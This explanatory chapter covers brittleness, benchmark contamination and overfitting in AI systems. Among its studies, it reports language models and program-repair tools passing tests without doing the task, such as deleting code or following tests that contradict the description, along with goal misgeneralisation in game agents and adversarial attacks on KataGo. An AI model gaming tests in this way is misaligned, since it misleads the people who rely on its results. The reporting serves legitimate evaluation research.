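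Results on GSM-Plus, another set of altered school problems, follow the same pattern. Kutakh (2026) reports in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* that the scores of models that reasoned in words fell by 14.0% when the numbers changed, but by 31.8% to 39.4% when the question contained unnecessary information.

### Keeping the method or changing it

A model can also fail by using a familiar method on a question that needs a different one. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 279 hard problems from MATH, a collection based on American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as few words as possible. The original method still solves one version, which makes it an altered question in the sense used here. The other version looks just as similar to the original but needs a different, harder method. Both have new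 answers, so a model cannot succeed by repeating a memorised answer.

The accuracies of six of the 18 models show how differently the two changes affected them.

| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
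| MetaMath-13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The two top-scoring models, both reasoning models, lost almost no accuracy when the altered questions could be solved by the same method. MetaMath-13B lost most of its score. Its accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on problems from MATH's training set, but rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on problems from the test set. The model had apparently overfitted, memorising many training problems while being able to solve few others.

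Every model did much worse when the problem needed a new method, but those versions are harder by design, so a model that didn't rely on memorisation would also lose points. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation, such as assuming that a condition from the original problem still held. The percentages are rough because the samples are small. If the 40% applies to all of o1-mini's errors on the harder versions, memorisation accounts for about 9 of the 16 points it lost.

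One of these problems asks for the probability that three people picked at random from a round table of ten are sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the harder version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must therefore sit consecutively with the second presenter in the middle. This is true in only a third of the consecutive seatings, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could find the new method, but not reliably. It was right in half of 20 tries, and only 30% of its mistakes came from reducing the problem to the original and answering 1/12.

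Huang and colleagues also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution could make it worse at the harder version, because it followed the example too closely.

### School problems on a newer model

Kutakh repeated the name-and-number test on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from 2025. The test used 1,000 altered questions drawn at random from GSM-Symbolic, each paired with its original. When the model reasoned in words, it got 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions right, a drop of 1.3 percentage points.

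The model solved only the original problem in 18 pairs and only the altered version in five. If the changes made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have about a 1% chance of occurring, according to a paired test, so the drop is probably real. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the pairs come from about 100 templates and trouble with one template can count several times. Kutakh also had the model write programs to solve the problems, either all at once or step by step. Neither method helped, with drops of 1.7 and 1.4 points.

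Some of the remaining failures may be due to ambiguous questions. One problem says that Allan has 40 cannolis and buys 60 more, along with "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The number of cannolis could be the 60 he bought or the 100 he now has. Haiku 4.5 solved the original nearly every time, but on 11 altered versions it failed twice when reasoning in words and nine times when writing programs. A model that had seen the original's answer in training would favour the intended reading, but might do so less reliably on the altered versions. This is only a guess from one question, but it shows how altering a question can lower accuracy without any fault in the model's arithmetic.

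### Scrambled competition problems

School mathematics problems have become too easy to distinguish the best models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) takes problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, and changes their text in 13 ways without altering the mathematics. The mildest changes insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives, or replace words with their opposites and supply a list of the replacements. Others reverse the word order, write the problem in a zigzag across a grid, or interleave the letters of two problems. Each prompt includes an explanation of the change and an instruction to recover the original text before solving the problem.

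The researchers tested three leading models from early 2026 and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, perhaps because people also scramble text to get forbidden requests past a model's safeguards. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, but it doesn't show whether the model can do the mathematics. The worst-affected open-weight model lost 54% of its accuracy on average across the 13 changes, and some changes reduced a model's accuracy to zero.

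Much of that loss is probably not brittleness as defined earlier, because not all the changes are as small as inserting "not not". Interleaving two problems letter by letter is a large change that would slow anyone down, and reversing a word breaks it into unfamiliar tokens. Recovering the text also uses up part of the 32,000-token limit on answers, and the researchers counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong.

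To separate reading from reasoning, Golikov and colleagues gave the models several unaltered problems in one prompt, raised the token limit to 128,000 and scored only the last problem. All the open-weight models did worse on a problem after working through others. They attribute this to the model's earlier working, which draws attention away from the current problem. If so, a long stretch of unscrambling would lower performance in a similar way, even in a model that can solve the unscrambled problem.

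The open-weight models all date from 2025, and the largest has 120 billion parameters. They are older than the three leading models and probably much smaller, so the results do not show that open-weight models in general are brittle. The best ones released since may do better.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

In November 2026, Google researchers released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that combines altered questions with repeated tries. They collected 544 questions that people find easy and tested 18 models on them. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but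 keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the main measure, they got an average of 85.8% of the question families entirely right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

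Faisal says the family score requires 16 right answers, four tries at each of the four questions, and Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also describes it as answering correctly 16 times in a row. The score is easy to misread as requiring only four right answers, one for each question. On that reading, a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent slips, would pass $0.97^4\approx88.5\%$ of families. This is close to the actual 85.8%, so random slips would seem to explain nearly all the failures.

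| Assumption, with 97% accuracy on single tries | Expected family score |
|---|---|
| Four answers needed, independent slips | 88.5% |
| Sixteen answers needed, independent slips | 61.4% |
| Sixteen answers needed, each family all right or all wrong | 97% |

The models scored far above 61.4%, the family score expected at 97% accuracy if errors were independent, so their errors are clustered in some families. At 97% accuracy, a model makes an average of 0.48 errors per family of 16 answers. Only 14.2% of families contain an error, so those families have about $0.48/0.142\approx3.4$ errors each. If errors were independent, more families would contain an error, but those families would have only about 1.2 each. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are also clustered. Its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a family score of 70% if its errors were independent, but it scored 92.4%.

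The best models are almost perfectly reliable on most families of questions but struggle with a few. This clustering of errors does not show why they struggle. Four wrong answers out of 16 could mean that a model failed one variant on every try and always solved the other three. That would be brittleness, provided the variant is no harder than the others. The same score could also mean that the model failed each of the four questions once, which would suggest that it finds every version of the task difficult. The top five models all solved every family at least once, but this seems to require only one correct answer per family, so it fits both patterns.

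Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, so models' error rates on easy questions in general are probably lower than on this test. Human raters also made mistakes on the seed questions, but this doesn't mean they cannot count mugs. According to Faisal, they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the single-try scores of the best models.

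Most of the remaining errors, 73%, were mistakes in reading images. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. Only 58% of the questions include an image, so on average an image question went wrong at least about twice as often as a text question. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text. This makes sense if the model has misread the picture at the start, because careful reasoning from a count of five mugs still gives the wrong answer when there are six.

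Inconsistency also affects AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that every model it tested solved substantially more tasks at least once than it solved every time. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little.

### Where brittleness remains

Changing the names and numbers in school problems now causes language models very little trouble. Even a small model like Haiku 4.5 loses only about one point, and some of that loss may come from unclear questions. Rearranging the text can still make mid-sized open-weight models fail, though much of the difficulty is in recovering the original text. The strongest models are most clearly weak on images, where they can misread a picture they had read correctly once its layout changes.

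Models from 2024 and early 2025 also did much worse when questions included irrelevant sentences or needed a new method, but models have improved too much since then for those figures to be a good guide. A new test with irrelevant sentences should ask each question many times, with and without the extra sentence, and give the same questions to people. A model is brittle in the strict sense if it always solves the plain version and always fails the version with the extra sentence, while people solve both.

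Altered problems that need a new method are harder than the originals, so researchers could instead compare each one with an equally difficult problem that does not resemble any well-known problem. If models do worse on the altered problem, its resemblance to a familiar one is misleading them. If they do equally well on both, the extra difficulty explains why they do worse than on the originals.

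Faisal reports that each question in Humanity's First Exam was run six times, so the existing data may be enough to distinguish brittleness from general unreliability. Researchers could count the question families in which a model solves one version on all six tries and fails another on all six. Examining the model's internals where its answers flip between versions could then show whether it misread the question or used the wrong method.

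## Do high scores come from fitting the test?

A held-out test reliably estimates expected error only if nothing about the test has influenced the solution. Researchers often break this condition without meaning to. They may compare designs on the same public test for years and keep whatever scores best, or train a language model on web pages that include the test questions. An optimiser can also use the tests directly, as when a program rewrites code until every test passes. In each case the score can rise without the solution getting better at the task.

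### One test for a whole field

For most of a decade, researchers compared image networks on the same 50,000 photos from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They published the designs that scored best and built the next ones on them, so the field was running something like an evolutionary search that selected for accuracy on those photos. Researchers commonly worried that much of the apparent progress was overfitting.

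In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They took photos from the same sources as the originals, gave labellers the original instructions, and ran models from across the decade on the new photos.

| Model | Test | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
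| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| PyramidNet | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Random features | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |

Every model did worse on the new photos, but the ranking barely changed. Write $S$ for the original test, $S'$ for the new one, and $\mu$ and $\mu'$ for the distributions they come from. The rise in a model's error then has three parts:

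$$L_{S'}-L_S=\underbrace{(L_\mu-L_S)}_{\text{fit to the old test}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mu'}-L_\mu)}_{\text{changed distribution}}+\underbrace{(L_{S'}-L_{\mu'})}_{\text{luck in the new test}}$$

The ImageNet models' drop in accuracy on new photos is too large to be due to chance. With 10,000 photos, the 95% margin of error on a model's accuracy is about one percentage point, and the models lost 11 to 14 points.

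Recht and colleagues found that newer models lost less accuracy on the new photos than older ones did. If fit to the old test were the main cause of the drop, newer models should have lost more, because they came after more rounds of tuning on the same photos. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its original accuracy, minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old photos came with about 1.11 points on the new ones. By this formula, a model that raised the old score from 70% to 80% raised the new one from 57.5% to 68.6%. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69.

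The remaining explanation is the changed distribution. The researchers made three versions of the new ImageNet test from one pool of correctly labelled photos. The versions differed in how often labellers had picked each photo when asked to find examples of its class.

| Average share of labellers who picked the photo | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
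| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A small difference in how people chose the photos changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the worst and best networks that came after AlexNet. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new photos as on the originals, which suggests that the new photos were harder only for the models. So the drop shows that the models are weak under a changed distribution, but it doesn't show overfitting.

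Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how scores can fall while the ranking holds. Each photo has a difficulty, drawn from a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each network has a skill $s$. The network's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-m}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. With $m=0$ and $\sigma=1$, networks with skills of 1 and 1.5 score 76% and 86%. Raising $m$ to 0.5 lowers the scores to 64% and 76%. The order is the same, and the better network loses less, as in the real data. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

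Their results do not rule out every kind of overfitting. If years of tuning had inflated all the scores by the same two points, for example, the ranking and the slope would be the same. But it is hard to overfit a test just by choosing between models. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true accuracy of 78% and make independent errors. On a test of 50,000 photos, the best score would be only about 0.6 points above the true accuracy. Real networks share many of their errors, which makes the gain from luck even smaller.

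### Test questions in the training data

The altered versions of GSM8K could not settle whether contamination had raised models' scores, since the original questions may simply have been easier.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), at the data company Scale AI, addressed that issue in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model, and called the collection GSM1k. They matched it to GSM8K on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked it out 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems were no harder.

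| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | −2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

With tests of this size, a change of two or three points for one model could be luck, but the larger drops are not. They recur across whole families, such as Microsoft's Phi models and the smaller models from the French company Mistral. These models had overfitted, but they had also learned a method for solving the problems. Phi-2 lost about six points and still solved half of the new problems, none of which it could have seen.

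The leading models of 2024 showed almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues think the main reason is probably that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. If so, the absence of a drop does not show that the training data were clean, because a model gains little from memorising the answer to a problem it can already solve. The developers may also have filtered their training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason, because Mistral would then have had to filter carefully for its largest model alone.

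The drop for any one model also depends on the prompt, so the individual figures are less reliable than the general pattern. With a different set of worked examples in the prompt, the drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, and the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5.

Contamination explains only part of the drops in score. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K questions, a sign that the questions were in their training data, tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.36. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet their scores barely dropped. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it did not assign the questions especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on each step of its working, which may have taught it the kinds of reasoning that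 GSM8K needs. Developers can also overfit by collecting training problems that resemble the test, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

### Completing a question from its opening

The clearest sign of contamination is that a model can recite the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to complete it. The models included Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the test sets included MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing part word for word.

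| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests appeared after Qwen2.5's release. The two AIME years are especially useful to compare because the competition's style stays the same, although each year has only 30 problems. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A related Qwen model, given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", reproduced the rest of the question, about perfect powers and $2^{24}$, and gave the correct answer, 7.

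This kind of recall can mislead researchers about what a training method does. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. Other researchers had found that Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose even when the rewards were random, while Llama's barely improved or got worse. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, then generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement on these expressions.

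Their explanation depends on a limit in the training method, which stops an update from raising or lowering a token's probability by more than 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and random rewards push it both ways about equally. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit restrains only decreases. Even random rewards therefore make that token more likely on balance. A memorised answer consists mostly of such high-probability tokens, so random rewards make the model more likely to produce it.

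The evidence that Qwen had memorised MATH-500 is very strong, but there is weaker evidence that this explains the gains from random rewards, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from the model learning to use the expected answer format.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination has also damaged programming benchmarks. SWE-bench uses real bug reports from 12 public Python projects. A model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented 500 of these problems that people had checked, and this set became a standard measure for new models.

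In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because some of its tests were faulty (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required an implementation detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked for extra features. One problem description covered a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other errors that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

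The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the test. If the remaining problems are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so scores could rise only about three more points before a model would have to pass flawed problems.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than the 6.0 points the best score had gained in the previous six months. This doesn't show that contamination caused the whole rise, because earlier models may have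 solved some of the same problems.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the report for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. These examples show that contamination exists, but not how much it raised each model's score.

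OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases. The research group Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the test, but lists its own evaluations on 484 of the 500 problems. There is a case for keeping such a record, because many older models have no score on the newer tests. The scores are still useful for comparing two models at 40% and 70%, though a gap of two points near the top means very little.

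### Code written to pass the tests

Hidden tests matter because an optimiser that has access to the tests may pass them without doing the task. Early program-repair tools often did this. GenProg, for example, makes many altered copies of a faulty program and searches for one that passes every available test, including a test that exposes the bug.

Zichao Qi, Fan Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches that GenProg and two similar tools had produced, and found that the overwhelming majority were wrong. GenProg had reported fixes for 55 bugs, but only two were correct. Most of the patches amounted to deleting part of the program. If a program crashes while reading a certain kind of file, removing the code that reads it is enough to pass a test that checks only for crashes. Qi and colleagues then built a tool that could only remove functionality, and it found at least as many correct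 patches as each of the others.

Edward Smith, Earl Barr and colleagues (2015) gave two program repair tools one set of tests and judged the patches on a separate set. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix it. Tests that covered more of the program led to better patches. The tools did no worse than novice programmers, who also overfitted to the tests.

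Language models write much better code than those tools, but they can also pass tests without doing what the task asks. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini (2025) measured this by altering tests to contradict the written task, so that a program could pass only by violating the description. On one set of altered SWE-bench problems, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. This shows that the model often prioritised passing the tests over following the description, but it doesn't show how often the model writes narrow code when the two agree. A programmer who noticed the conflict might also decide that the test was the more recent instruction.

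A solution can pass any finite set of tests and still fail on other cases, just as a rule can fit the first five square numbers and give the wrong sixth. Keeping some tests hidden helps, provided they check what the task requires and not one programmer's way of doing it. Hidden tests become less reliable if developers run them after every change and keep the versions that score best, because the tests are then part of the score being optimised, even though no model was given them.

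### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot recall the answer to a problem that has no known answer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an unreleased model had produced many results on open mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game has a list of variables, each with $k$ possible values, and a list of rules that each link two variables, such as "$y$ equals $x+3$ modulo 5". Once one variable in a rule has a value, exactly one value of the other satisfies the rule. If some choice of values satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and letting the rules determine the rest. The conjecture concerns games in which a few rules conflict. Under the conjecture, for every small $\varepsilon$ there is some $k$ for which it is NP-hard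 to distinguish games where some choice satisfies at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules from games where no choice satisfies more than a share $\varepsilon$. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) calls the Unique Games Conjecture an iconic question in the study of how hard problems are. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is NP-hard.

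The proof comes with a version checked in Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of an earlier set of OpenAI results that this kind of checking removes the need to trust the model. People still have to check that a formal statement matches the intended question, just as they have to check that a software test covers the intended behaviour.

A model may solve a problem listed as open by recalling a solution that has already been published. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out that the model had found solutions other people had already published. Recall is a much less likely explanation for the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Specialists had worked on the conjecture for over twenty years, and when rumours of the proof spread in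 September 2026, three of them hurried to publish a partial advance. Dana Moshkovitz, one of the specialists, told Aaronson that the proof depends on a "completely new" code, a way of storing information so that a few checks reveal errors. It differs from the two codes that researchers in the area usually try.

So the model did more than recall a familiar argument or change the numbers in one. It surely drew on methods from its training data, as mathematicians draw on methods they have learned. The proof also doesn't look like a lucky result of an enormous blind search, since OpenAI reports that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Most of the results are also general. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that only 78 of the 372 problems (21%) involved finding a counterexample. The others needed an argument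 that holds for every case in some range. This is strong evidence against the narrow-solution view, at least if that view means that trained systems succeed only on close relatives of their training instances. It fits the general-rule view, but also a version of the partial-rules view in which a system can combine partial methods in new ways.

Open problems can also serve as a test, because their solutions cannot be in the training data. Epoch AI has built such a test from unsolved Erdős problems. Answers must be checkable by computer, so a model has to formalise its proof as well as find it. After an OpenAI model settled one of Erdős's questions about distances between points, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could therefore fail this test even if it had found a correct proof.

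Neither kind of success shows how reliable a model is on ordinary questions. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of those as full solutions, Leech and colleagues report, which is about 6% of the problems attempted. That rate is extraordinary for famous open problems, but it can't be converted into an error rate for everyday work, where the questions are far easier. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the papers within a day of release because of errors that hadn't been caught beforehand.

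A proof checker makes an unreliable method useful, because failed attempts waste only computing time. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts would include at least one success more than 99% of the time, and Lean would identify it. Someone who asks a model to count the mugs in a photo gets one answer, with no checker to catch a mistake.

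## Does more varied training remove the brittleness?

An obvious remedy for brittleness is to train on more varied cases, as Thompson did by evolving circuits on several chips. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on game-playing agents, because they can use software to generate as many new levels and opponents as they want.

### A paddle moved by a few pixels

In the arcade game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained agents on the standard game with A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method at the time, then tested them on altered versions. When the paddle was a few pixels higher, agents that saw only the screen averaged 0.6 points, and agents that also received labels for the objects averaged 11.1. The researchers' own system, which learns cause-and-effect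 rules about objects, averaged 41.4, slightly more than its 36.3 on the standard game.

This often-cited result is weaker evidence of brittleness than it looks. Kansky and colleagues did not report how the A3C agents scored on the standard game, so their results don't show how far the scores fell. They also trained the agents on only 200,000 frames, so some of the low scores may simply reflect poor play. Still, the result is easy to explain. The paddle had the same height in every training game, so an agent could score just as well by tracking the ball's position on the screen as by tracking its position relative to the paddle.

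### How many levels are enough

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how much training variety an agent needs. They built CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward.

The researchers trained eight agents, each on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels. A ninth agent got a new level in every game, about two million in all. If the other agents played a similar number of games, the one with 100 levels played each level about 20,000 times, and the one with 16,000 played each about 125 times. They then tested all nine agents on new levels from the same generator.

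Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and the gap between training and test scores was still noticeable at 16,000, the largest fixed set. The ninth agent, which had no fixed set, did best on new levels. Switching to a better network also raised scores on new levels at every set size. With 500 training levels, replacing some of the agent's moves with random ones helped more than weight penalties and other standard safeguards against overfitting, possibly because it took the agent into situations it would otherwise have avoided.

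OpenAI later extended the approach to 16 games in the Procgen benchmark, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Researchers commonly train on only 200 levels of each game and test on the full range, as *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did. These scores show how well a method generalises from a few levels, but not whether training on more levels would close the gap between training and test performance.

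### The coin at the end of the level

All these levels come from one generator, so adding more of them doesn't vary anything the generator keeps fixed. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

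Even training on a very large number of levels does not prevent the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.1% of the time. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it 55.5% of the time, because coins often lie on the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at staying alive.

Varying the coin's position worked far better. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably, and raising that share helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in the level, including where no training coin had been. This is good evidence that it had learned to look for the coin, since a habit of running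 to the right would not have led it to those coins.

Other games needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and they learned to go to the corner. When the researchers gradually enlarged the area around the corner where the cheese could appear, agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

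### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. It chooses each move by looking ahead, and the positions it examines are counted in *visits*. With a few thousand visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players. Its training games vary widely, but its opponent always chooses moves the same way it does.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These attackers could see how KataGo's network evaluated any position, but not its internal settings. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by tricking it into passing too early and ending the game while behind. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

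A new attacker, trained against the patched version, found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. The attacker itself loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

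KataGo's developers began training it against the ring attack in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the attack was under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo.

| KataGo version | Defence | Attack | Attacker's wins | KataGo's visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No early passing | Ring | 95.7% | 4,096 |
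| May 2023 | Ring positions in training | Original ring attack | 0 of 50 games | 32 |
| May 2023 | Ring positions in training | Retrained ring attack | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | More training of the same kind | Retrained ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | More training of the same kind | New trick without a ring | 91% | 512 |
| May 2024 | Positions from both December attacks added | Retrained ring attack | 56% | 65,536 |

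The training reliably stopped the attacks it covered, but retrained attackers kept finding new versions. These changed the shape of the ring and the stones inside it, but people find them about as easy to defend against as the old ones. KataGo behaved more as the partial-rules view predicts, with a separate defence for each kind of ring, and evidently had not learned the general rule that people use.

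Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which a new attacker trained against KataGo and KataGo then trained against that attacker. The final version beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it, even at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, which had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits.

KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judged groups of stones from local patterns, which might fail for large rings. That network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. A ring attack retrained against this program still won 78% of games. The researchers think self-play is a likely cause, since an opponent with the same weakness is unlikely to try the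 attack. If they are right, more self-play would help as little as more CoinRun levels with the coin at the end.

### Imitating answers or trying things out

After learning from general text, language models usually get further training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own attempts, which gives it more varied answers to learn from.

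Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on a model with 11 billion parameters. One task was to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. Training used compass directions such as "north", and the test used "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rules. The researchers also changed what the model saw, by switching from black to red cards or from New York to other cities.

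| Change in the test | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New direction words, streets as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New direction words, streets as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
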